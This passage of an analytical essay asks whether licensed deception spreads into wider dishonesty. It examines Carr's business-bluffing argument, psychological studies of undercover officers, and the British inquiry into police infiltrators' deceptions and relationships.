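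Some steps in Carr's argument are weak whether or not business resembles poker. The law permits plenty of unethical conduct. Gillespie's example is a teacher who favours some pupils for reasons unconnected with their work. *Of Dice and Men* objects that Carr treats games and poker as interchangeable, although only some games involve bluffing. Chess players compete fiercely with all the pieces in view, and a runner doesn't need to mislead anyone about how fast she is. Even if business were a game, we would still have to ask why it should be one that involves bluffing.

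The philosopher Daryl Koehn attacks the comparison between business and poker because an argument from analogy is only as strong as the similarities behind it. The most important difference, according to Gillespie, is that people's livelihoods and plans depend on business. They give up part of their lives to earn the money they spend, and he thinks this gives them a right not to be deceived about what they buy.

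Gillespie thinks ordinary morality already makes allowances when doing one's duty would require too great a sacrifice, so he does not insist that everyone in business always be candid. A driver whose brakes fail on a mountain road, for example, may hit the car in front instead of going over the cliff. Similarly, a company whose rivals all spy on it may have to spy on them to survive. But its managers should recognise that nobody ought to be spying, and should try to change the practice if they can. Carr gives them no reason to try, because he treats whatever people generally do as the standard.

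### Who has agreed to play

Carr's comparison depends mainly on whether the people a business deceives have agreed to it. Two property developers haggling over a site may both expect some bluffing, but the tenants who later rent the flats haven't agreed to be lied to about the fire doors. A poker bluff takes money from another player, whereas lies in business often harm people who don't know that anyone is bluffing.

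Even the negotiators may not have agreed to be lied to. In *A Lie Is a Lie*, Sherwood holds that lying in business negotiations is no less wrong than lying anywhere else. He argues that people never say they agree to be lied to, so any agreement must be tacit. Tacit agreements can normally be put into words without changing anything, but if a negotiator openly agreed to accept lies, the conversation would become almost meaningless.

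In *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, Strudler (2023) argues that people can consent to being lied to. In the parlour game Liar, Liar, players win points by telling false stories about their lives, and a player who complained about being lied to would look absurd. Their consent doesn't spoil the game, because they don't know which statements are false. But Strudler doubts that negotiators do consent. He holds that a customer who expects a car dealer to lie has not thereby agreed to it. Applbaum makes a similar point about voters and politicians.

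Strudler instead defends lies about the worst price one would accept by arguing that the other side has *assumed the risk*. He imagines Paolo, a puritan who joins a poker game after announcing that nobody may lie to him. The others laugh, but he sits down anyway. Paolo hasn't consented to being lied to, but he knows it will happen, he is free to leave, and it would be unfair to make everyone else change their game for him. Strudler thinks some negotiators are in the same position. Sherwood (2025), in *An Unreasonable Assumption*, rejects this defence and questions whether lies about one's price limit are morally different from lies about other facts that matter to a deal.

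I think Strudler is right about Paolo, but his argument doesn't help Carr much. Paolo can spend his evening somewhere else, whereas most people can't avoid looking for a job or renting a home. They also often know less than the other side and may not realise they are taking a risk. Assumption of risk may excuse a bluff between two experienced developers, but it can't excuse most of the deceptions on Carr's list.

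Two other defences have similar limits. Thomas Carson thinks misstating one's bargaining position is usually permissible if one has good reason to believe the other side is doing the same, and usually wrong otherwise. That protects a customer who is being straightforward. Fritz Allhoff argues that bluffing is acceptable because all rational negotiators would endorse it. Varelius (2006) finds this argument implausible in *Allhoff on Business Bluffing*. It is not obvious that all rational negotiators would endorse bluffing. Suppose a seller would accept $200,000 and a buyer would pay $210,000. If the seller insists on at least $220,000 and the buyer swears he can't go above $190,000, they may miss a deal that would have suited them both.

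### Treating ordinary life as a game

Carr's argument suggests another way licensed deception might spread. A poker player could keep his habit of honesty and still become more deceptive, because he comes to regard more of his life as a game. He would never lie to a friend who wanted an honest answer, but he now thinks of job interviews, dates and insurance claims as poker. He believes he has permission to deceive in more situations, though he is no more willing to deceive without it.

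Carr's own example illustrates the difference. A salesman called Tom is giving a sales talk when an important customer asks him to contribute to the campaign of a politician Tom doesn't support. He pays, and the talk goes well. His wife, Mary, is furious when he tells her. She eventually says that she can't blame him, but something is wrong with business if he has to choose between his family's security and his principles. Carr comments that Mary saw a moral problem where Tom saw a question of strategy. Gillespie agrees with Mary. On her view, Tom had an excuse, but he still has something to regret and a reason to want things to change. If paying was only strategy, he has neither, and he will presumably pay more easily next time.

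Someone who thinks this way can even come to see his own honesty as self-interest. The lecture outline *Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”* lists among Carr's claims the view that business people who follow ordinary moral rules do so out of self-interest. A player who tells the truth to win trust for a later bluff also acts out of self-interest. A businessman who comes to see all truthfulness this way may tell the truth for years without being honest in the sense that requires good motives.

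Reclassifying a situation as a game isn't always a mistake. A woman who learns from poker that a rival company's "final offer" may not be final has understood something true about negotiation. Thinking this way corrupts her only if she starts to see games where the other people have not agreed to play or have no fair chance to refuse.

Some evidence suggests that calling something a game can change how people behave in it. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross reported in 2004 that people were about twice as likely to cooperate in an experiment when the researchers called it the Community Game as when they called it the Wall Street Game, although the payoffs were identical. The bankers who reported more winning coin tosses after thinking about their jobs may also have seen the task as something to win, but that result did not replicate among bankers elsewhere. In both experiments the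 researchers supplied the label or the reminder, so neither shows that years of playing a game lead people to apply its label to other things unprompted.

Researchers could test whether poker does this by giving players and non-players a list of situations, such as selling a used car, applying for a job and telling a partner about a debt, and asking in which of them misleading people is part of the game. They could then give everyone a chance to deceive somebody in a few of these situations. If poker leads players to reclassify situations as games, players should count more of them as games than non-players do, and deceive people only in those. If poker makes deception a habit, players should also deceive people more than non-players do in situations they themselves say are not games.

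Someone who sincerely thinks of an encounter as a game should also accept being deceived in it. The study by Palomäki and colleagues hints that manipulative people may not. The researchers asked players how they felt about losing to a *slow-play*, in which an opponent with a very strong hand pretends to be weak. This is as legitimate as bluffing, and most players did not much mind it. The researchers expected Machiavellian players to mind it least, but these players were more likely than others to feel angry or exploited, or to feel that the opponent was playing dirty. They also took ordinary losses harder, so they may just have been bad losers. But if people like this do come to see business or marriage as poker, they may claim the right to bluff without granting it to anyone else.

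## Undercover officers: studies of symptoms and discipline

If practising deception corrupts people, undercover officers should be among the worst affected, because their only licence to deceive is official authorisation and long operations require them to lie in daily life as well as at work. Researchers have studied undercover officers since about 1980, usually asking whether the work makes them ill and only occasionally whether it makes them behave badly.

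### Short purchases and deep cover

Undercover assignments can last from a few hours to years, according to *Mental Health Issues in Undercover Police Officers* (Moretti and colleagues, 2025). An officer who buys drugs from a stranger on a street corner may tell half a dozen lies and be back at the station within hours. An officer on a long assignment may have to move house, change how he lives and keep up a criminal's manner all day.

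*Psychological Services for Law Enforcement* (Reese and Goldstein, 1986) collects papers from a symposium at the FBI Academy. In one of them, *Stress in Undercover Policing*, the psychologist Gary Farkas distinguishes plainclothes officers, who will identify themselves as police when necessary, from officers in deep cover. A deep-cover officer carries false papers, changes his hair and clothes, and has very little contact with his family, friends or other police. His task is to befriend the members of a group and secretly collect evidence against them.

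Farkas retells some of the stories that made people worry about undercover work. Dan Black, the youngest sergeant in the history of his Californian police force, spent two years undercover among drug dealers and became an alcoholic and a drug abuser. He went back into uniform, got divorced and left the force. Two months later he robbed a bank at gunpoint. Patrick Livingston, an FBI agent with an excellent record, worked undercover for two and a half years and was later arrested for shoplifting. He said he had been slipping into his undercover persona when he didn't need to, and did not know why.

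These stories appeared in *Playboy* and *Newsweek*, which were unlikely to cover an agent who returned to ordinary work without trouble. A 1980 FBI study is a little more systematic. Based on interviews with 76 agents who had done a lot of undercover work, it reported that some came to sympathise with their targets' views and suffered a "corrosion" of their values. But without similar interviews with agents who had never worked undercover, it is hard to tell whether undercover work caused these changes.

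### Disciplinary records in Honolulu

Farkas did have a comparison group. The Honolulu Police Department had asked him for advice about a former undercover officer who showed signs of stress, and he persuaded it to let him study all its former undercover officers. He matched the 68 who still worked there with colleagues who had never worked undercover, were of the same sex and race, and were similar in age, marital status and length of service. The final analysis covered 67 pairs. Farkas counted the internal investigations into each officer's conduct, but only for periods when both members of a pair were on uniformed patrol. A civilian commission had decided whether to uphold each complaint.

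The former undercover officers and the comparison group had similar records of breaking rules, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Farkas had expected the former undercover officers to have broken more.

| Officers with at least one complaint | Formerly undercover | Never undercover |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent, upheld | 36% | 39% |
| Violent, upheld | 7% | 15% |
| Non-violent, not upheld | 27% | 25% |
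| Violent, not upheld | 33% | 39% |

This is a better test of spillover than stories about bank robbers, because it compares officers' behaviour after leaving the role with that of similar people who had never been in it. But the study is small, and its figures for upheld non-violent complaints are compatible with a true rate among former undercover officers anywhere from about 19 percentage points lower than the comparison group's to about 13 points higher.

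More importantly, the study did not measure dishonesty separately. Violent infractions included excessive force and overbearing conduct. Non-violent ones included neglect of duty and sleeping on duty, and would presumably have included falsifying a report. The records also cover only conduct that somebody noticed. If undercover work had taught officers to lie better, they could have broken more rules than their colleagues without being caught more often.

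Farkas also had no baseline. Only about 7% of Honolulu's undercover officers had attended recruit school before they started. The department sent some successful applicants straight into undercover work so that nobody in a small community would know they were police and they would not pick up police language and mannerisms. These officers had no earlier patrol record to compare with their later one. But this system may have reduced self-selection. About a quarter of the officers said they had felt a great deal of pressure to accept the assignment if they wanted to join the police at all, so the group probably contained fewer people who were keen on deception than a group of volunteers would.

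### More undercover work and more trouble

Girodo (1991), in *Drug Corruption in Undercover Agents*, assessed a large group of undercover agents and found that those who had done more undercover work had more drug, alcohol and disciplinary problems.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Farkas compared officers who had worked undercover with those who never had, while Girodo compared agents with more and less undercover experience. The Honolulu officers in Farkas's study had spent an average of 13 months undercover, and none more than four years. If trouble starts only after several years, Farkas would have found little of it and Girodo a good deal. Farkas did not report whether officers with longer assignments had worse records, which would have helped to settle this.

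Farkas and Girodo also counted different things. Farkas counted infractions committed on patrol, after the assignment had ended. Girodo included drug and alcohol problems, which undercover work could cause without making anyone less honest, for example when an agent drinks with dealers twice a week to keep up his cover.

Another possible explanation is that agents with more experience have had more time to get into trouble. Suppose that every agent has a 5% chance of a disciplinary problem each year, however long he has served. About 10% of agents will have had at least one problem after two years, and about 26% after six. A researcher who counted problems over whole careers would find more of them among experienced agents, even though nobody's conduct had worsened. Farkas avoided this problem by giving both members of each pair the same amount of time on patrol.

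The Honolulu comparison left out officers who had quit, and they may have been the worst affected. Of the 12 former undercover officers who had left the department, five returned a questionnaire. They reported much more criminal activity during their assignments than anyone else, with an average rating of 3.8 against 1.6 for former undercover officers who had stayed. The nine officers who were still undercover averaged 1.0, but they had to answer without anonymity, after meeting Farkas in person. Still, including the 12 who left could not have changed the result much. Even if all of them had later committed a non-violent infraction on patrol, the share of former undercover officers with an upheld complaint would have risen only from 36% to about 46%, and the comparison group had presumably lost some troublesome officers too.

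### Personality and opportunity

Girodo's own explanation combines personality with circumstances. For most of the agents, the risk of drug corruption was associated with poor impulse control, neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low moods) or a desire to try new experiences. Agents with what Girodo calls a disciplined self-image were at lower risk, although they too had the appetite for risk that the work requires. He suggests that some traits lead to misconduct only when circumstances provide an opportunity.

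If this is right, agents who do more undercover work could get into more trouble for two reasons. More time among drug dealers gives impulsive agents more opportunities to misbehave, and people who crave new experiences may ask for more undercover work.

Police forces can try to screen such people out. Michigan State Police's *The Ultimate Role Conflict* (1990) recommended psychological assessments to identify high-risk candidates, and exercises that imitate undercover work to identify those who are good at it. If a force does this well, its undercover officers will start out steadier than their colleagues, and a comparison like the one in Honolulu will underestimate any harm the work does. That probably wasn't a serious problem in Honolulu, because the officers Farkas studied had served between 1969 and 1981, and even in the late 1980s, none of the state and provincial forces that replied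 to a survey by Michigan's committee had a selection programme for undercover work.

Screening for skill could cause a different problem. Moretti and colleagues describe an analysis by Semrad which concluded that being believable and seeming honest are fundamental to undercover deception. A force that selects for these qualities will end up with officers who are unusually convincing about their own honesty, whether or not they are honest.

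Research on police stress gives some support to the part of Girodo's explanation about circumstances. *Stress and deviance in policing* (2008), by Michael Arter, whose dissertation, *Undercover and under stress* (2005), was on undercover assignments, compared officers in different police duties. Officers who reported more stress also reported more deviant acts, and deviance fell when they moved to less stressful duties. Deviance caused by a settled vice should persist after a transfer. However, the deviance, as Archibald and Akers describe it, included shouting at citizens, using excessive force and failing to do one's duty, so these findings are weak evidence about lying.

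Studying people who deceive for months without the danger, drugs and stress of undercover work would help show whether the deception itself does any harm. *Undercover Law Enforcement Stress* (Faupel and Watson, 1988), which draws on interviews with 28 undercover operatives in Georgia, suggests a possible group by comparing undercover work with academic field research. Some sociologists have joined groups without revealing that they were studying them. They are not offered cocaine as a test of whether they are police, but if years of befriending people under false pretences makes someone dishonest, they should be at risk too.

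### When the false identity comes back

Livingston said he shoplifted because he had slipped into his undercover persona without meaning to. In *Dissociative-type identity disturbances in undercover agents*, Girodo, Deck and Morrison (2002) investigated how often this happens and to whom. They studied 48 federal police officers during three weeks of undercover field exercises. Half trained as operators, who actively presented a false identity, and half as coverpersons, who concealed their identity more passively. One class of officers used hypnosis to picture another self, and a second used ordinary imagination.

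The officers reported whether their false identity had unintentionally reappeared outside the exercises, and whether they had seen this happen to anyone else. It happened more to officers who scored high on a dissociation questionnaire and to those who had changed their physical appearance. Observers also noticed more reappearances among officers who had pictured their undercover selves in imagination exercises and tended to use the same method in the field. Reappearances were no more common among the operators, although Girodo and colleagues had expected them to be, because operators did more active pretending.

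These results resemble some of the findings about actors. People already prone to losing touch with themselves seem to carry a part into their private lives when they imagine being another person and look like that person. The number of people they have fooled does not seem to have this effect. This puts deep-cover officers at greater risk in one respect, since almost all of them have to change how they look.

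With about 24 officers in each role, the study is too small to rule out an effect of active deception. The coverpersons also practised concealment, so the study compared two kinds of deception rather than deception with honesty. Becoming absorbed in their new identity may also have led officers to change their appearance more.

If a false identity returns, as when an officer absent-mindedly answers to his cover name in a supermarket, he is not lying, because he does not intend to mislead anyone. Girodo (1985), in *Health and legal issues in undercover narcotics investigations*, had already dismissed the popular idea that playing a false identity for a long time gives agents multiple personalities. In Honolulu, 21% of officers said they had often or always felt "unreal" while undercover, but only 3% of former undercover officers said the same about the period afterwards.

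### Distress during and after the work

Farkas also gave 82 current and former undercover officers a questionnaire on how often they had experienced 21 symptoms before, during and after their assignments. The table gives the percentages who answered "often" or "always" for five of these symptoms.

| Symptom | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive suspicion | 15% | 44% | 20% |
| Nervous tension | 13% | 39% | 10% |
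| Loneliness or isolation | 19% | 37% | 38% |
| Marital or relationship problems | 11% | 28% | 14% |
| Guilt | 7% | 11% | 7% |

Most symptoms rose during the assignment and then fell most of the way back, but loneliness did not fall. About half of the officers said they had developed psychological problems, which began after five months on average. These figures depend on the officers' memories, which for some meant looking back more than a decade.

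Being unable to talk about the assignment was the best predictor of symptoms during it, accounting for 48% of the variation in symptoms between officers. This suggests that secrecy was harder to bear than deception, although unhappy officers may remember everything about the assignment as worse, including how little they could say about it.

Kevin Love, the psychologist who carried out the Michigan study, later worked on a much larger survey of symptoms, which compared 254 serving undercover officers, 239 former ones and 578 officers who had never worked undercover (Love and colleagues, 2008). According to Moretti and colleagues, the former undercover officers reported the most depression, mood changes, drug use and family problems. But the serving undercover officers reported fewer symptoms than the officers who had never worked undercover. If undercover work steadily wore people down, the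 serving officers should have reported more symptoms than those who had never done it.

Several explanations are possible. Forces may choose unusually healthy people for undercover work, or serving officers may hide symptoms that would end an assignment they enjoy. Officers who struggle may leave sooner. The work may also do its damage late, or the hard part may be returning from it. A comparison made at a single time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

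*Undercover Policing* (Macleod, 1995) has the advantage of following the same officers over time. Macleod, a psychiatrist, assessed 37 New Zealand officers within days of the end of their operations and again after six months, one year and two years. Serious psychological difficulties affected 16%. One of these officers developed post-traumatic stress disorder and another major depression, and the others in this group had great trouble returning to their old police identity and way of life. Another 24% needed counselling but recovered with only minor difficulties, and 59% reported no trouble readjusting. About 60% thought the experience had done them good, for example by making them more confident.

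Macleod also noticed that officers became more narcissistic, meaning preoccupied with themselves, during training and then during the excitement of the operation. Those with moderate narcissism seemed to be the most successful. This is one of the few hints in the research that the work changes a trait and not just a mood. But it is only a clinical impression, because Macleod did not use psychological tests, and a young officer might reasonably feel proud after deceiving a gang for a year.

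Five undercover officers described their anxiety in interviews with Curran, which Moretti and colleagues summarise. The officers kept thinking about the risks and felt watched or followed, and the women also feared sexual assault. Some drank to calm themselves, while others exercised. Not all of them had problems with their sense of identity.

Moretti and colleagues searched four databases and found 365 records, but could include only six studies, all from the United States, Britain, New Zealand and Canada. One of the six reported 19 of the 22 items on a reporting checklist for studies of this kind, and the others reported about 12 to 14. None of the results directly concerns honesty, which is unsurprising because the search combined "undercover" with words such as "trauma", "anxiety", "drug" and "alcohol", and not with words such as "lying" or "cheating".

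### Guilt, betrayal and truthfulness

Symptoms like these are not signs of dishonesty, and corruption might even make an officer feel better. In Honolulu, officers with longer assignments reported slightly less severe symptoms, and a study by Girodo found less depression among agents who had spent more time undercover. They may have learned to cope, or the unhappiest officers may have asked to end their assignments early. But we would also expect these results if lying gradually stopped bothering them.

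The low figures for guilt are just as hard to interpret. Only 11% of the Honolulu officers said they had often or always felt guilty while undercover. The others may have believed, perhaps correctly, that their work was justified, or they may have stopped thinking about it.

Macleod's observations count somewhat against the second possibility. At the end of an operation, every one of his officers acknowledged having betrayed criminals who had become friends, and sadness was common. If they had lost the sense that it is bad to deceive a friend, they would not have seen their licensed deception as betrayal.

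In Honolulu, 16% of the undercover officers said they had frequently developed friendship or loyalty towards people involved in crime, and another 39% said they had done so occasionally. Kant would have expected this of people who feign affection. Officers who formed stronger attachments also reported committing more crimes, with a correlation of 0.40. Loyalty to the people they were deceiving, rather than a growing taste for deceiving them, may therefore lead officers to misconduct. The influence could also go the other way, since committing crimes with people can bring officers closer to them.

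*Vice Isn't Nice* (Pogrebin and Poole, 1993) comes closest of the studies to describing officers' private lives. It draws on interviews with 40 current and former undercover officers from three federal agencies and eight police departments in the Denver area. Pogrebin and Poole report that habits from undercover work often had "spillover effects" on officers' families and friends, meaning that the habits disrupted those relationships. Such habits need not involve deception. An officer can swear at dinner or always sit facing the door without deceiving anyone. Some officers said that taking on a criminal identity made it almost impossible to be their ordinary selves off duty. This is evidence that the boundary around the role can be weak in undercover work, as people who believe in role separation would expect, but it doesn't show whether officers carried lying into their private lives.

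Reports and testimony would be a better place to look for lies, because an officer is licensed to deceive his targets, not his supervisor or a court. Girodo warned in 1985 that agents' ways of coping with certain paranoid reactions might contaminate the evidence they collect. A frightened agent might, for instance, hurry through a meeting and later fill the gaps in his notes with what he assumed the dealer had said. That would put falsehoods into a case file even if the agent were honest.

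Where officers wear hidden recorders, researchers could compare the recordings with the officers' written accounts of the same meetings. If fear distorts the accounts, errors should be most common after dangerous meetings and should sometimes help the suspect. If practice at deceiving has made officers dishonest, errors should become more common the longer an officer works undercover, even after quiet meetings, and should nearly always favour the prosecution or the officer.

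## Long-term police infiltrators in Britain

The Undercover Policing Inquiry, a British public inquiry, has checked undercover officers' accounts of themselves more thoroughly than any researcher studying police stress. It has compared what former officers say with police and Security Service files, and with the memories of people they deceived. Most of these officers served in the Special Demonstration Squad (SDS), a secret unit of London's Metropolitan Police that infiltrated political groups from 1968 to 2008.

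### Four years under a false name

The Metropolitan Police (the Met) set up the squad in July 1968 to gather intelligence about a coming demonstration against the Vietnam War. According to the Undercover Policing Inquiry's *Tranche 1 interim report* (2023), the first officers had no training and hardly any disguise beyond scruffier clothes and, where necessary, a false name. The squad continued after the demonstration, and the inquiry found that by 1973 it had 12 officers in the field at a time, each typically staying for about four years. They befriended activists, went into their homes and took posts such as branch treasurer, and some used the identities of dead children.

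Sir John Mitting, who chairs the inquiry, concluded that the squad's purposes did not justify these methods. He found that only three of the groups it infiltrated between 1968 and 1982 posed a serious enough threat. But he also found that the great majority of officers and their managers worked conscientiously and believed that what they did was lawful. An officer could therefore deceive people for four years without good reason and still do nothing he thought was wrong.

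### Sexual relationships

Sexual relationships are the best-documented excess by officers while undercover. An internal Met report, probably written in 2014 or 2015, listed 24 allegations of such relationships against 19 undercover officers, and the inquiry has since identified seven more officers, according to The Justice Gap's *The uncertain future of the Spycops inquiry*. The internal report acknowledged that officers had relationships both to strengthen their cover and "for their own gratification".

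In the early cases where Mitting could judge an officer's motive, the officer had not used the sexual relationship as a tactic. Vincent Harvey, who infiltrated the Socialist Workers Party in the late 1970s, slept with two activists, and neither relationship helped his work. An officer known only as HN21 slept with a woman he met on a course he was taking under his cover identity. Another, HN302, slept once with an activist he had befriended. He thought the friendship might have strengthened his cover, but said he had not sought the friendship for that reason.

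Carlo Soracchi's motive is less clear. In his statement to the inquiry, he said that he began a relationship with Donna McLean for comfort after his mother's death, and that as far as he knew she was not an activist. McLean thinks he wanted to gain the trust of her friends, whom he was spying on.

To estimate how common such relationships were, we need to know how many undercover officers there were. The Undercover Policing Inquiry's *Who is involved* lists 118 from the SDS. The Week's *Spy cops inquiry* gives a combined total of 139 for the SDS and the National Public Order Intelligence Unit (NPOIU), a similar unit that operated from about 1999. The 26 officers in the Met's and the inquiry's counts may include some from the NPOIU, so the table gives a rate for each total.

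The table also divides the SDS officers by whether the inquiry has published their cover names. The Guardian's *Who were the undercover cops who deceived women into sexual relations?* (2025), together with the evidence about Harvey and an officer known as HN60, identifies at least 20 SDS officers with published cover names. HN21 and HN302, whose cover names remain secret, disclosed their relationships voluntarily.

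| Undercover officers | Number | Known or alleged to have had relationships | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDS and NPOIU together | 139 | 26 | 19% |
| SDS, if all 26 served in it | 118 | 26 | 22% |
| SDS, cover name published | 70 | at least 20 | at least 29% |
| SDS, cover name not published | 48 | at least 2 | at least 4% |

About one officer in five is therefore a reasonable minimum, though officers dispute a few of the allegations. The true rate could be much higher. A woman who knew her boyfriend only by his cover name cannot report him as a police officer unless somebody publishes that name or she discovers who he is. The Met's internal report said that several possible victims did not know, and the Met chose not to tell them. The inquiry may also have been more willing to name officers whom women had already accused, which would explain part of the gap between the last two rows.

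The 118 also include 12 officers whose deployments began and ended within the same calendar year, seven of them in 1968 or 1969. These 12 had little time to form relationships. If none of them did, the rate among the other 106 was about 25%.

These percentages measure how many officers had relationships, not how many became dishonest. An officer who had one drunken night with an activist counts the same as Mark Jenner, who lived with a teacher known as Alison for five years.

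### Lies to wives and employers

Jenner was married with children throughout those five years. Soracchi was married too, and his wife became pregnant with their second child while he was living with McLean. *UCPI Daily Report, 24 Feb 2026* (Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance, 2026) reports McLean's evidence that Soracchi went away one weekend a month, supposedly to see a son in Cornwall. He was presumably visiting his wife and child across London. He displayed real family photographs in McLean's flat, but none of his wife.

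Some officers' wives knew about the undercover work. Before one officer started in the late 1970s, two managers visited his wife and promised to look after his safety. But wives did not necessarily know about their husbands' relationships with other women. *Undercover police officers' wives had lives 'shattered' by relationships with female activists* (Dearden, 2020) reports that a barrister for former wives told the inquiry that press revelations about the relationships had "blindsided" them. HN21 told Mitting that he was ashamed of betraying his wife.

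The secrecy of the job may explain an officer's lies to his wife about where he has been. Lies to hide an affair do nothing for the operation, so they look like deception spreading from work into private life, but men in every occupation tell them. The job gave these officers a chance to have an affair and a ready excuse for being away, and either could have led to the lies without any change in their honesty. To detect such a change, we would need to know whether they deceived their wives more than other unfaithful policemen did.

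Family life could also suffer without any such betrayal. The officer known as "Graham Coates" believed the strain of his deployment had caused his divorce.

Expenses offer a different test, because an officer has no permission to deceive the force that pays him. At the hearing about Soracchi, the inquiry's barrister produced a rent book found in an SDS filing cabinet. It showed "Carlo Neri" paying £685 a month for McLean's flat. McLean had never seen it. She said the rent was £320, that Soracchi gave her about £150 in cash every month or so, and that someone had forged her initials. The landlord had supposedly initialled it too, but was in the United States throughout.

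Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance concludes that Soracchi forged the book to inflate his expenses. If he did claim the full £685, he kept more than £500 a month. The group is hostile to the squad, and the inquiry has not yet ruled on the matter. But in 2024 the Met's barrister admitted more generally to the inquiry that officers in the squad had claimed illegitimate expenses, according to Police Spies Out of Lives' *Peter Skelton KC representing Metropolitan Police at Undercover Police Inquiry* (2024).

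False expense claims are closer than sleeping with an activist to the dishonesty that critics of licensed deception fear, because officers who make them deceive their own side for money. Undercover officers' spending was also unusually hard to check, since a manager could not easily phone the landlord.

Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance reports that in 2001 James Thomson, who infiltrated hunt saboteurs, accused one of them of trying to bring a gun from France as part of a plot to murder a fox hunter. The man, known to the inquiry as L3, learned of the accusation only in 2025 and denies it entirely. If L3 is telling the truth, Thomson may have invented the plot and lied to his own managers, or he may have believed a false story someone told him.

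### Officers who went back

A few officers kept up or resumed their deception when the operation no longer required it. Mike Chitty spied on animal rights activists from 1983 to 1987. After his deployment ended, he socialised with them again under his old false name and tried to persuade a woman he had deceived to resume their relationship. A woman known as Maya says that an officer called "Rob Harrison" reappeared seven years after vanishing, persuaded her to leave her boyfriend, spent one night with her and disappeared again. He has declined to comment.

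These cases are the best evidence for habituation in the record, because both men deceived people when their jobs no longer required it. Even so, Chitty may not have acquired a taste for lying. He had spent four years among people who liked him as Mike Blake, and he could not see them again without either confessing or using that identity.

Other officers who became attached to people they had deceived told them the truth. "Christine Green" revealed her identity to an activist and later lived with him for years in remote cottages. Jim Boyling disappeared from the life of an activist, Rosa, and returned the next year to tell her who he was. They had two children, but she later left for a women's refuge, alleging abuse that he denies. The inquiry heard evidence that "Jim Pickford" had to end his deployment early because he wanted to tell a woman he was a policeman. A settled habit of deceit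 would not lead anyone to confess. Attachment could explain both the confessions and Chitty's return, much as Kant's remark about pretended affection would suggest.

### Lying to investigators

HN60, who used the name "Dave Evans", spied on animal rights activists and socialists from 1998 to 2005. He told Operation Herne, the Met's own investigation, in 2013 and the inquiry in 2022 that he had had no sexual relationships while undercover. In 2024 a member of the public saw the activist Helen Steel give evidence about another officer, and information then emerged about HN60's relationship with a woman known as "Olivia". He admitted the relationship in July 2026.

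Thomson also denied having any relationships before admitting to two, each of which lasted at least a year. In 2017 "Phil Cooper" (HN155) told two risk assessors that he had slept with perhaps two or three women, possibly a few more. Four days later he read their draft report and had them remove a phrase saying that the encounters followed drinking. In 2019 he said that they had misunderstood him and that there had been no sexual activity. Mitting did not believe him, because he had presumably read the rest of the paragraph when he corrected that phrase.

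Harvey admitted sleeping with an activist called "Madeleine" but said it happened on only one night. She remembered him visiting roughly weekly for up to two months and usually leaving before dawn. Her manager at work had joked about this habit in a diary entry in January 1980, and Mitting accepted her account.

In his written statement, Soracchi says he was with McLean for about 14 months, but the dates he gives, September 2002 to November 2004, span 26 months. Andy Coles denies having any relationship with a woman known as Jessica, who was 19 when she says it took place. The Met does not accept his denial, but Oslobođenje's *Seks, laži i uhođenje*, a BBC story in Bosnian, reported in October 2026 that he was maintaining it.

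Other former officers volunteered information that reflected badly on them. HN21 and HN302 told the inquiry about relationships they had hidden from their managers. Harvey supplied the details that allowed the inquiry to trace Madeleine. Peter Francis exposed the squad's spying on the campaign for justice for Stephen Lawrence, a murdered black teenager, and admitted that he had slept with two activists. "Graham Coates" described one of his target groups as wishful thinkers and agreed that nothing in his reports suggested a serious threat, which weakened the case for his own deployment. Mitting found almost all the officers' evidence valuable, particularly on personal relationships, which the files rarely mentioned.

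The recent hearings make the squad look worse than the whole record does. Garden Court Chambers' *Sarah Hemingway instructed in Tranche 3 of the Undercover Policing Inquiry* names three undercover officers who testified between October and December 2025, and the chambers' notice of April 2026 names five more who had testified by the end of March. At least six of these eight had relationships or face allegations of them, compared with about one in five of all the officers. An inquiry naturally calls the people who have most to answer for, so anyone who judges undercover work by those witnesses will overestimate the damage.

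### Competing explanations

The wish to avoid blame is enough to explain most of the denials, and people who have never worked undercover also deny affairs. Nearly every disputed statement plays down conduct that could damage an officer's reputation. HN60 changed his account only after other evidence had appeared. HN21 and HN302, who confessed freely, gave evidence in closed sessions and kept their anonymity, so they had less to lose by telling the truth.

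Practice could still have made the denials easier, or made officers more confident that investigators would believe them. The inquiry's files might help to distinguish habitual lying from lying to avoid blame. From November 1974 the Security Service kept a nearly complete record of the squad's intelligence, which could be used to check officers' statements about harmless matters, such as which meetings they attended. After 40 years, an honest witness and an officer who lies only to protect himself would both forget some of these details, but a habitual liar might invent them.

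Selection is harder to assess, because the inquiry has no test of the officers' honesty before they joined. The squad does not seem to have looked for philanderers. In *Ex-wives of spycops speak of 'profound ongoing psychological impact'*, Rielly reports the former wives' allegation that it sought married men because marriage would keep them grounded. If so, the policy meant that most officers who slept with activists would also be deceiving their wives, whatever their character before they joined.

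Weak supervision contributed. The activist Kate Wilson, whom the NPOIU officer Mark Kennedy had deceived into a two-year relationship, won a human rights case against the police in 2021. The judges found that Kennedy's superiors knew of the relationship, chose not to know, or negligently missed obvious signs. Jenner's official reports did not appear to mention his relationship with Alison, according to GhanaWeb's *Married and manipulating police spy faces inquiry*. Alison concluded that his managers either had covered it up or were entirely incompetent.

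Some officers say their managers tolerated the relationships. "Matt Rayner" said his managers knew about his two-year relationship and did not tell him to stop. He called such relationships a "grey area", neither encouraged nor prohibited. Francis said sex with activists was regarded as part of the job. Buksh's *Met spy admits relationship was 'open secret'* reports that Jenner told the inquiry his own behaviour was cruel but his superiors accepted it. Trevor Morris still defends the practice and called the Met commissioner's apology for it outrageous.

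Officers have an obvious reason to blame their managers, but the Met had no such reason to agree with them. *Undercover officers had tacit approval on sexual relationships* (Lander, 2014) reports that Operation Herne found informal, tacit authority for sexual relationships, but no explicit approval. In 2024 the Met admitted that it had let "a culture of exceptionalism and impunity" develop in the squad, and also blamed wider sexism in the force.

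If a tolerant culture developed over time, relationships should have become more common. Morning Star's *Met's 'deeply misogynistic culture' allowed spycops to deceive women into sexual relationships* reports that at least six of the officers who served between 1974 and 1982 had relationships. There were 12 officers in the field at the start of that period and about three replacements a year, so roughly 36 would have served, and about one in six had relationships. The inquiry's list shows about 30 officers who started in 1990 or later. At least 11 of them, or about one in three, had relationships or are alleged to have had them.

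The increase fits a culture in which newcomers learned from colleagues what they could get away with, as Bok feared would happen in professions that deceive. Habituation would predict it only if later officers deceived more or for longer, but deployments had already settled at about four years by 1973. However, some of the increase may reflect better detection, because the women in the later cases were younger when the scandal broke and probably easier to trace.

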